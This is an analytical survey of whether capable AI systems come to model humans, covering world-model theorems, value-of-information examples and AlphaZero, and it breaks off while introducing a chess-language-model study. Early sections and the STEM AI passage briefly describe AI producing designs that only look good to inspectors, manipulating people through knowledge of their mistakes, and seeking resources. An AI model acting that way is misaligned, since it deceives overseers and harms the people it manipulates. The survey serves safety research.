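# Whether capable AI systems are driven to model humans

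## The argument that capable systems will come to model people

Most AI systems work around people or on data that people produced. A delivery robot meets pedestrians, and a chatbot learns from text that people wrote. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, argue that a system good enough at predicting or planning in these settings will learn to model people, whether or not its developers intended it to. The argument is informal, and how widely it applies depends on the task and on what counts as a model of a person.

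The 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, describes a highly capable AI that is asked to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data for a made-up city and then for stranger ones, and each time it returns plausible designs with supporting arguments and figures. The design involves engineering matters such as gradients, tunnels, train spacing and power supply, but it also depends on facts about people. The number of trains a line needs depends on how many people board, which depends on where they live and work, how far they will walk and what they will do if the fare goes up. Engineering facts also can't settle what makes a transit system good, because that depends on what its passengers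 want.

Some researchers want AI without human models because a system that knows what people approve of may produce a bad design that looks good to its inspectors, and a system that knows what mistakes people make has much of what it needs to manipulate them. If transit design and most other useful work require this knowledge, these researchers must either give up that work or accept the risk.

### Three degrees of human model

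Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" mainly for models of what people value, which a system learns from stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, though they also include attempts to imitate other parts of human thought. The argument about capable systems needs a broader definition, so here a *human model* is anything inside a system that lets it predict what people do, think or want. These models vary greatly in how much of a person they contain, and it is easy to show that a system needs a simple one and then mistakenly conclude that it needs a detailed one.

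The weakest form of human modelling is a *statistical proxy*, a variable that carries the effects of human behaviour without representing people. A program that forecasts boardings at a station from the hour and the weekday uses two such proxies. It will get the morning peak roughly right without representing any commuters. A *behavioural model* predicts people's actions from their circumstances, without representing their beliefs or aims. It might use a household's income, car ownership and distance from the station to predict how often its members take the train. A *psychological model* represents what people believe, want or are likely to misjudge. A planner could use one to work out that passengers avoid a line because they still think it runs late, two years after the operator fixed the delays, and that advertising would fill more seats than extra trains.

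Roboticists distinguish behavioural from psychological models in much the same way. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), studies a self-driving car that has to deal with a human. The car can treat the human as a black box and learn directly how that person acts, or it can treat the human as an agent and let a "theory of mind", an account of how such an agent chooses, guide the learning. Swamy and colleagues examined the theory of mind both in an ideal form and with mistaken assumptions, which they expect in practice. A psychological model therefore adds assumptions about what people are after, not just extra detail, and these assumptions can be wrong.

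The three degrees are also not a ranking by accuracy. In principle, the most accurate model of a passenger would track every atom in her body and contain no beliefs or wishes, but nobody could collect the data for such a model or run it. Beliefs and wishes are useful in a model because a few facts about what someone wants can replace an enormous number of physical details. Whether a system represents them depends on its data, its computing power and what it has to predict.

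### The premises

The way developers make current AI systems is a reason to expect that these systems will come to model people without anyone planning it. Each system is a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. In *training*, an automatic procedure changes those numbers little by little so that the system's output scores better on some measure. For a forecasting system, the measure is the gap between forecast and outcome. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In *self-play*, the system learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself, so it can gain skill without any record of human play. Developers choose the measure, the data and the environment, but for the most part they do not choose what the adjustable numbers come to represent, and internal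 machinery that improves the score tends to stay.

With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People cause much of the variation in most real environments.
2. A system that predicts or plans well in an environment must track the causes of variation there.
3. Training selects for systems that predict and plan well.
4. So capable systems will come to model people.

A good deal hangs on the word "track". Let Y be the number of boardings at one station in a given hour, and let X be the hour and the weekday. The variance of Y, which measures how far it strays from its average, splits into two parts:

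Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here Var(E[Y | X]) is the variation that the clock and calendar account for, and E[Var(Y | X)] is what remains once a forecaster knows the hour and weekday. Suppose the total is 100 and the clock and calendar account for 90. People cause all 100, since every boarding is somebody's decision, but a perfect model of every passenger would let the forecaster cut the average squared error by only 10 more. The pressure to model people comes from that remainder, and its size can't be worked out from the share of the variation that people cause.

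The remainder grows when habits change. A strike, a school holiday or a new office district breaks the old connection between the hour and the size of the crowd, and a system that has learned only that connection can no longer predict the crowd reliably. A system that has learned how people travel in various circumstances may still be able to. The premise about tracking therefore has some force in a changing city but rather little in a settled one. A theorem on *world models*, a system's internal predictions of how its environment will change given what the system does, gives the premise mathematical support, but a world model need not represent people at any particular level of detail.

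The premise about training also needs a qualification. Training selects for a good score on the data and environment the developers chose, and it produces more general abilities only to the extent that they improve that score. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system that learns in a procedurally generated virtual environment, which is built by an algorithm, to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. Predicting the next word of an email means predicting what its writer will do, whereas an algorithm that lays out random mazes has no human habits for a system to learn. Even when a human model would improve the score, training might not produce one, either because the procedure doesn't find it or because the capacity it needs would improve the score more if used for something else.

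The premises therefore show only that a capable system will probably model humans to some degree if it learned in an environment full of people and has to predict or plan there. To conclude that it will have a psychological model, one must also show that proxies and behavioural models leave something important unexplained for the task in question.

### Three routes: prediction, planning and the task itself

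The station forecast shows how a prediction task can make information about people useful. People affect the quantity the system has to forecast, so information about them can reduce the error, though a proxy for that information is often enough.

Proxies are less reliable for planning than for forecasting, because a planner has to predict the results of actions that nobody has taken yet. The new city has no passenger records, and records from another city show how people respond to a different network. If the planner adds a line, some drivers will leave their cars at home, some passengers will switch from the bus, and in time shops and flats will go up around the stations. The hour and the weekday carry no information about any of this. A forecaster needs P(Y | X), the probability of a given number of boardings at a given hour, while a planner needs P(Y | X, do(a)), the same probability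 if the planner takes action a. Regularities observed without an intervention can fail after one. A behavioural model has an advantage here because it relates what people do to their circumstances, so the planner can put in the new circumstances. Even a behavioural model may not be enough if people can guess what the planner intends. Landowners who learn that a station is coming will hold out for a higher price, and to predict this the planner has to represent what they know and want.

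The specification of a task can also contain information about people, which Kumar and Garrabrant discuss under the heading "implicit human models". A transit system is for people to use, so it is hard even to specify the task without modelling them. Even a set of abstract-looking puzzles contains information about the people who designed it, especially if they tuned the puzzles to encode some problem that people care about. Explicit objectives also usually leave out things that matter to people, so designers turn to vaguer and more indirect instructions and leave the machine to work out what they meant. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling humans.

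Each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the set of behaviours still open to the system. An instruction to keep every gradient below four per cent provides some bits that a system can use without knowing anything about people. An instruction to build something the residents will be glad of is just as short and could rule out far more designs, but only if the system already knows a lot about residents.

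Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that seemingly independent tasks leak "at least a little information" about their human origins, not that a system needs this information to do the tasks. The information affects training only if using it raises the score. A program that solves a puzzle by exhaustive search gains nothing from knowing who set it, but one that has to guess may gain quite a lot, much as a student who has seen old exam papers can guess what the examiner likes to ask.

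A developer who wanted to prevent a system from modeling people would have to address prediction, planning and the task statement separately. Prediction does not require modeling people if they do not affect the quantity being predicted, and planning does not require it if nobody reacts to the plan. The task statement is the hardest to separate from people because a person always wrote it.

### Consequential for what?

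The evidence that people cause much of the variation in most real environments depends a great deal on what one measures, even though the claim sounds obvious.

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated the mass of all the solid objects that people have made and still use, most of it concrete and gravel. At the start of the twentieth century, it equalled about 3 per cent of the mass of all living things. It has since doubled roughly every 20 years, and the two became equal in 2020, give or take six years, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. This comparison leaves out the water in living things, and including it moves the date to 2037, give or take ten years. Human bodies, by contrast, make up about 0.01 per cent of living mass.

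Land-use data support the same conclusion. According to *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*, cropland covered 12 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land by 2000 and pasture covered 22 per cent. By the early 2000s, human activity had altered more than 75 per cent of the ice-free land biosphere.

These figures support the argument less than they might seem to, because people account for very little of the week-to-week variation in the buildings and roads they have made. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that human-made mass grows by about 30 billion tonnes a year, which is under 3 per cent of the total. A system predicting what a landscape will look like next week can therefore do very well by assuming that nothing will change.

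Movement is a closer measure of what a system has to predict. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. People's total is about 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres, some 40 times that of wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. By this measure, a system that has to predict moving bodies on land has to predict people far more than wildlife.

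Marine animals, by contrast, account for about 30,000 gigatonne-kilometres a year, several times the human figure, so someone forecasting where the fish will be tomorrow night should mostly study fish. But Rosenberg and colleagues also estimate that the marine figure was about 80,000 in 1850, and they attribute the fall mainly to commercial fishing and whaling. A forecast over a century would therefore have to account for people too. Whether people matter to a prediction depends on the quantity being predicted and on how far ahead the system has to look.

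In some places people hardly matter over any period a planner cares about. In December 2025 the Mars rover Perseverance drove 210 metres one day and 246 metres two days later along routes planned by an AI, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The AI used orbital photographs and slope data to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid a continuous path with waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. The rover also carries its own scheduling software, the On Board Planner, which makes decisions on the spot to save time and energy, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines's *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). The terrain does not respond to anyone's plans, and people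 remain in the task only because somebody on Earth decided where the rover should go and how much risk to the vehicle was acceptable.

### What "driven" could mean

Two years after the post, Garrabrant discussed human models in public with Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind. It became clear early on that Garrabrant was asking whether a given system models people at all, while Shah was asking whether the task gives a system an incentive to model them.

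Garrabrant's question needs some test for the presence of a human model. He reached for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the internal state of the system and P is what people do, then

I(S; P) = H(P) − H(P | S)

where H(P) is the uncertainty about what people do and H(P | S) is the uncertainty left for someone who has seen inside the system. A listener objected that this sets the bar too low, and Garrabrant replied that he had not meant it as the actual test. The objection is sound. A station clock has mutual information with the crowd on the platform, since anyone who reads it can make a better guess at the number of passengers, and nobody would call the clock a model of passengers. The listener preferred something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. Someone who already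 knows the time learns nothing more about the crowd from the clock, so the clock would fail that test, as it should. The same test would also dismiss many statistical proxies, which means that the answer to "is there any modelling at all?" depends on whether proxies count.

Shah thought it was a mistake to treat the question as yes-or-no. He argued that if "incentive" is taken broadly enough, there is always some incentive to model people, because a system needs some information about human preferences to do anything that people like. He proposed rating how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that the rating depends mainly on what the developers are trying to get the system to do, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. A system for physics would rate low even if people supplied the feedback, while a system for sales or marketing would rate high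 whatever the source.

Garrabrant objected that feedback can also give a system information about people. In several safety proposals, people judge how a system reaches its answers as well as whether the answers are right. Results in physics can be fairly independent of people, but judgements about good reasoning carry information about the people who make them, and the system will pick it up. Shah conceded this and guessed that such feedback might multiply the amount of human information by ten for a physics system (a number he said he had made up), but add one per cent for sales or marketing. His claim about the task still holds as a claim about what matters most, but the choice of feedback makes the largest relative difference for the tasks that looked safest.

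He also suggested that even a *STEM AI*, a proposed advanced AI that would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, might want more resources and study people to get them, if it had goals and became capable enough. This drive would come from neither the task nor the feedback. This is a claim about instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal, and it has to be defended separately.

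On the incentive reading, a task drives a system to model people to the extent that a better human model would raise the system's score. This reading is more useful because it can be investigated case by case, but a task's incentives don't settle what the system doing it contains. The AI that planned the route on Mars was one of Anthropic's Claude models, general-purpose systems that learn from a vast amount of human writing and are used mostly to answer people. The drive across Jezero Crater belongs near 0 on Shah's scale, yet the system that planned it almost certainly contains human models of every degree, because its training rewarded them long before it was given the Mars task. Shah's rule holds for such a system only if "the task" means everything its developers trained it to do, and not just its current job.

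## What proofs about capable agents imply about models of people

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), published a mathematical version of the idea that a good planner must track the causes of variation around it. Their theorem appeared under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that keeps a system near a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats the theorem as the classical statement of the view that competence requires a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem proves much less than its title claims. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state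 in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby interpreted that fixed response as a model. But the response could be the same in every state, so a fan that runs constantly, whatever the temperature, would count as a model of the server room it cools.

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, repaired the good regulator theorem by making the regulator store what it has learned before it finds out which of many goals it must meet. The regulator then can't rely on one fixed response, because it has to keep whatever information any of the goals might require. A theorem by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind also relies on a variety of goals, and it is the best mathematical support so far for the argument about capable systems.

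### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The environment in the theorem is a *controlled Markov process*. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′ with a probability P that stays the same over time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what came before. The agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

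A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by chaining simple ones together and joining chains with "or". In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a sequence of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. The agent is a fixed rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. If its *failure rate* is δ, its chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

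The proof gives the agent goals that work as bets. Suppose a hospital robot calls a lift, and P is the probability that the lift arrives empty. The robot must flash a red or green light, then call the lift 50 times. It succeeds if it flashed red and the lift comes empty at most k times, or if it flashed green and the lift comes empty more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the lift comes empty, so the best it can do is bet on the more likely outcome, and the light shows which one it picked.

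As k rises from 0 to 50, the robot switches from the green branch to the red. At k = 0 the green branch is more likely to succeed unless the lift is nearly always occupied, and at k = 50 the red branch is certain to succeed. A perfect agent switches at the median number of empty lifts, which is within one of 50P, so a switch at k = 20 means P is about 0.4. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the complete table of transition probabilities, which is a world model, without anyone having to look inside the robot.

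An imperfect agent may choose the less likely branch when the two are close, which blurs the point of change. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt takes two sub-goals (call the lift, see what arrives) and the opening light takes one more. The error shrinks as the goals get deeper and as the failure rate falls. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals guarantee a model as accurate as one likes. Even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if its success rate stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible.

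No real agent meets this standard on every goal, but the proof requires it only for a small family of these bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further, to goals with only two chains each, and its error falls faster as the goals get deeper.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents outside the theorem's guarantee, because each agent failed completely on some goals. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. These agents planned with an explicit, learned world model, but the recovery method had no access to it. The experiment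 therefore shows that one can recover a model from behaviour alone. It doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit world model would develop one, so that claim depends on the proof.

The proof also shows only that the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information. An observer can work out how often the lift comes empty from the robot's choices, even if no part of the robot uses that number to plan.

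### Rare events and short horizons

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 when P = 0.5, so the agent's model can't be far wrong about an event that happens half the time. When P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so a model that assigns the event zero probability would still be within the permitted error.

This matters for people because some of the most important things they do are rare. Suppose the probability that somebody has pressed the lift's emergency stop is 0.01 on each call. Over 50 calls, the probability of no stop at all is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.6. "At most k stops" is therefore the likelier branch for every k, as it would be if nobody ever pressed the button. A perfect agent and an agent whose model leaves out emergency stops would make the same choice on all these bets. Their choices begin to differ only at 69 calls, when the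 probability of no stop falls just below a half. Reducing the bound to a tenth of P takes a depth of about 220 when P = 0.5 and about 22,000 when P = 0.01. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents with limited horizons or some tolerance for failure need only learn the more common transitions. Such agents may therefore not model an operator who intervenes once in a hundred runs.

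The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues call these agents *myopic* and prove in a second theorem that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the desired state at the next step. If all actions are equally good, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this with the old weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fails when several steps must be coordinated.

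Short-sighted systems can still need to model people. A program that picks an advert for each visitor and counts only the next click doesn't need to estimate that a visitor will click with probability 0.03. But unless the adverts are all equally good, it does need information about which advert suits which visitor, and this is information about what people do. The second theorem shows that the policy need not determine the click probabilities, but the policy may still contain information about the visitors.

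### When the agent cannot see everything

The original theorem requires the agent to see the complete state of the environment, which no system dealing with people can do. For example, a robot that sees a nurse in the corridor can't see where she intends to go.

Cifuentes removed this assumption and the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. His proof requires the failure rate δ to be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could meet the standard by tossing a coin on every bet. Allowing randomness also makes the estimates worse. With 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, his error bound is about 0.12, compared with about 0.07 in the original theorem.

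The theorem then holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. He explains that this is because the bets have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the right state, so it only needs to know which branch is likelier. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

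This last point limits how far the extension can support a claim about psychological models. A customer's beliefs are part of the true state of the world, but the agent can't observe them. If developers could set a goal such as "leave the customer believing that the parcel will arrive on Friday", and could score the agent on what the customer really believed, an agent that did well enough on many such goals would have to encode how its actions change beliefs. But developers usually have to score what they can record, such as a complaint, a click or a returned parcel. With goals of that kind, the extension doesn't guarantee that the agent models beliefs, though such a model might still help it predict complaints.

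Nayebi instead approaches hidden states through memory, and assumes only that the agent does well on average over a specified set of tests. Suppose a warehouse robot moves a box from shelf A to shelf B. On some days a worker watches, and on others she is on her break. When she comes back, the scene looks the same either way, but there is a 90 per cent chance that she will walk to B if she watched and to A if she didn't. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories will win half its bets on where she will go, when it could have won 90 per cent of them. Nayebi proves in general that an agent performs worse if its memory merges histories that call for opposite and confident bets. An agent with low average regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best possible result, therefore can't have such a memory.

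The difference the robot must remember is, in effect, a difference in what the worker believes. This is the closest any of the proofs comes to forcing a psychological model on an agent, but it is still not very close. The robot can manage with a purely behavioural model, made up of one stored bit that records whether the worker was present when the box moved and a rule that workers who were present go to B. In a busy warehouse with hundreds of boxes, where workers also tell one another where things are, the robot would need many such rules. It could probably get by with less training and storage if it learned once that people look for things where they believe them to be. Nayebi's theorem, however, covers only which histories an agent must tell apart, not how much training or storage that takes. It also applies only to differences that the tests bring out, and Nayebi says explicitly that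 no theorem of this kind can force an agent to separate states that its goals never test.

### People as part of the noise

A world model in these theorems covers the states included in a given description of the environment. For the hospital robot, that description might include only whether the lift is empty and which floor it is on. The lift arrives empty 40 per cent of the time because porters, patients and visitors also use it. A perfect world model at this level of description would treat this variation as chance, with a 0.4 probability that the lift arrives empty, and would not represent the people who cause it.

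Researchers who build AI to work with partners also face this problem. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that partners change what happens next in ways that simple prediction treats as noise, and proposes adding an explicit model of the other agents to the learned model of the environment. This addition would be unnecessary if every good world model already contained a model of other agents. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) likewise allows world models to leave out much of the environment and to represent different parts at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful.

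A description can treat only so much human behaviour as noise, because it has to be Markov. If porters remember that the robot held them up yesterday and now take the stairs, the probability that the lift arrives empty depends on the past as well as the lift's present state, so the theorem no longer applies to the two-fact description. One can restore the Markov property by adding to the state the facts about the porters through which the past affects their behaviour, such as their habits or their opinion of the robot. An agent that did well enough on goals stated over these richer states would have to encode how habits and opinions change. But the robot can't see them, which brings back the difficulty about goals that refer to hidden states. The proofs support a detailed human model only where the goals depend on the details.

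The assumption that probabilities stay the same over time fails for a related reason. People adapt to the systems around them, so the frequencies from the robot's first month may be wrong by its sixth. Nayebi addresses part of this problem with a result about *regimes*, background conditions such as a normal week or a strike. If two regimes call for opposite confident bets, an agent that performs well across both must keep track of which one it is in. But the result assumes a set of regimes fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a public that invents a new response to the agent.

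The original theorem also requires that every state can be reached again, but people can't always return to an earlier state. A patient who has heard a diagnosis can't return to not having heard it, and someone who has died can't return at all. The bets in the proof need many attempts at the same action from the same state, and a customer hearing a fiftieth sales pitch is not in the same state as when they heard the first. A company with thousands of customers can get round this by treating each new customer as a return to the state "new customer". Its sales system then has to learn how often a typical newcomer buys, which is a behavioural model of a population and contains rather little information about any one person.

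The proofs also leave open some questions about causes that a model of people would often need to answer. Richens and colleagues show that their agent need not represent which of two simultaneous things causes the other. If a crowded platform and a late train always appear together in the state, the agent can predict what follows from its own actions without representing whether the crowd delayed the train or the delay caused the crowd. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents do need a causal model to keep performing well when the environment itself changes, which is a stronger demand than meeting new goals in the same environment. Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what follows from each action doesn't, in general, settle counterfactuals, such as whether a passenger who took the train today would have driven had the fare been higher.

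### What a human model adds to a clock

The theorems start from a level of competence and work out what an agent must have learned. A designer, or a training procedure with limited capacity, faces the reverse question of how much competence a given piece of knowledge would buy. Decision theory answers it with the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do if it learns a fact before choosing:

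VOI(X) = E[ maxₐ E(U | a, X) ] − maxₐ E(U | a)

Here U is the payoff, a is the action and X is the fact in question.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A gives a reward of 10 if it is clear and 0 if people block it, and the two are equally likely. Route B always gives 6. Without information about whether A is blocked, the expected reward is 5 for A and 6 for B, so the robot takes B. If it has a human model that perfectly predicts whether people will block A, it can take A when A is clear and B otherwise, which raises its expected reward by 2, to 8.

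Now suppose the robot has only a clock, and the time of day correctly indicates nine times out of ten whether route A is clear. When the clock indicates that A is clear, A is worth 9 and the robot takes it. When it indicates that A is blocked, A is worth 1, so the robot takes B. The robot averages 7.5.

| What the robot knows | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| The clock, right 90% of the time | 7.5 |
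| Exactly when people will block route A | 8 |

The clock, a statistical proxy, captures three-quarters of the value, and the full human model adds only 0.5. If running that model reduces the payoff by more than 0.5 a trip, the robot does better without it. The result also fits the theorems. If the payoffs are chances of success in tenths, the robot with the clock succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the best possible robot 80 per cent. The shortfall is about 6 per cent of the best possible rate, well within a failure rate of 0.1, so a robot can meet that standard on this task with the time of day as its only information about people.

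How far this reassures anyone who wants AI without human models depends on numbers such as the clock's accuracy. In this example, if the clock is right with probability q and q is above 0.6, the full human model adds 5(1 − q) over the clock. If people change their habits and the clock's accuracy falls to 0.6, the clock becomes worthless and the human model is worth the full 2.

The stakes matter at least as much as the accuracy. Suppose that taking a blocked route has a payoff of −100, because the robot may hit somebody, and the clock is still right 90 per cent of the time. When the clock indicates a clear route, the expected payoff from A is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, which is −1. The robot should take B whatever the clock indicates, so the clock is worth nothing, while a perfect human model is still worth 2. The clock would have to be right more than 96 per cent of the time to be useful. A proxy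 that is good enough for scheduling deliveries may therefore be useless for avoiding injuries, even if it is equally accurate in both cases.

### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Other evidence comes from checking what very accurate predictive systems have learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary motion because physicists know the law that governs it. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

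Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had also learned Newton's mechanics by giving it a small amount of data on a new task and looking at how it extrapolated. They call this method an *inductive bias probe*. In the simplest version, they create many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the underlying state. They then check whether the model gives matching answers to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that don't. A system that has organised its knowledge around the true state should do both.

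When Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit model further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks. Models trained on the board game Othello similarly tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the arrangement of the board. This mattered in practice, since models that did better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

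These findings don't contradict Richens and colleagues. The orbit model learned one prediction task and did not have to pursue many different goals. It also did well at predicting the next state, which is roughly what their theorem requires of a world model. The theorem does not require the model to represent force. A system can accurately predict where every planet will be next week without a usable notion of gravity, and similarly it might predict what every customer will buy next week without a usable notion of what any of them wants.

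The result is also not a fixed limitation of such networks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated until it learned otherwise. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. Their networks then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted the network to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole path, and it came to represent forces. The same kind of network therefore learned either a description of the path or something like its cause, depending on how many past positions it received.

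For models of people, this weakens any inference from accuracy alone. A system that predicts human behaviour well may have a psychological model, or it may have many behavioural rules that work in familiar circumstances. Which one it has may depend on design choices unrelated to people. Researchers could apply Vafa and colleagues' probe here too, for instance by fine-tuning a shopping predictor on a few examples of what customers believed and observing how it extrapolates. But the probe needs a postulated set of states to compare with the system's answers. Newton supplied one for the planets, but for people there are only rival theories of what goes on in the mind. A poor result could therefore mean that the system lacks a psychological model or that the researchers tested it against the wrong one.

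## Chess and Go, learned with and without human games

Board games allow a cleaner test of how much training data matters, because a program can learn the same game either by playing against itself with only the rules or by studying records of games between people. The rules of chess and Go determine exactly who has won, so if a program develops a model of humans, that model must come from its data or its opponents.

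### Learning from the rules alone

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by self-play. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first learned from records of human games. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero.

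AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a list of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a number v that estimates the result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. At first the network's adjustable numbers are random, and so is its play. Training then repeats four steps.

1. From the current position, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it tries each move gives a new list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it takes some consequences into account.
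2. The program chooses moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z.
3. An automatic procedure adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and **p** moves closer to **π**.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The third step reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third discourages very large values of θ.

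Nothing in this loop carries information about how people play. The targets z and **π** come from the rules and the program's own search, and no person supplies a game, an opponent or an opinion about a position. The training could have run the same way if someone had written down the rules of chess and nobody had ever played it. People chose the search and network settings, but Silver and colleagues used the same ones for all three games, apart from an adjustment for the number of legal moves, so these settings can hardly contain much about chess players.

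AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest, though some critics later disputed the match conditions. It also won 90 games out of 100 against the shogi champion Elmo, and 60 out of 100 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The training procedure was general, but each network learned only its own game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Developers have since adapted self-play to formal proof.

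Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings by itself and played it often during training. Its play therefore has mutual information with human play, and would pass the loose test for human models that Garrabrant mentioned. But people and AlphaZero probably settled on the same openings because those openings are good, so AlphaZero would fail the stricter test, as the station clock did.

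### Why a perfect player can ignore its opponent

AlphaZero can do without a human model partly because of the kind of game it plays. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers games with two players where one side's gain is the other's loss. If x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves, and A is the table of payoffs to the first player, then

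maxₓ min_y xᵀAy = min_y maxₓ xᵀAy = V

The first player therefore has a strategy that earns at least V on average, whatever the second player does.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, V is 0. A player who chooses each move at random a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, this player still averages 0. A player who always chooses paper against that opponent wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Only a player with a model of the opponent can use the opponent's habit to gain this extra 0.25 a round. However, an opponent who notices that the player always chooses paper can switch to scissors and win every round.

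Both players in chess can see the whole position, so the best strategy doesn't need to be random. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, a perfect player would never lose, even if it knew nothing about its opponent.

Not losing is a modest aim, though. Suppose the perfect player gives a beginner a queen's head start. Every move loses against perfect defence, so minimax rates them all the same. To pick the move most likely to avoid defeat, the player has to know what mistakes beginners make. The guarantee also doesn't hold in games with partners or several rivals, such as Overcooked and Diplomacy. It applies only to perfect players, and AlphaZero and its successors are not perfect.

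### An estimate of skill that nobody asked for

Training on human games creates a different incentive, because the moves the program must predict depend on who is playing. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models' only task was to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules, board or information about the players.

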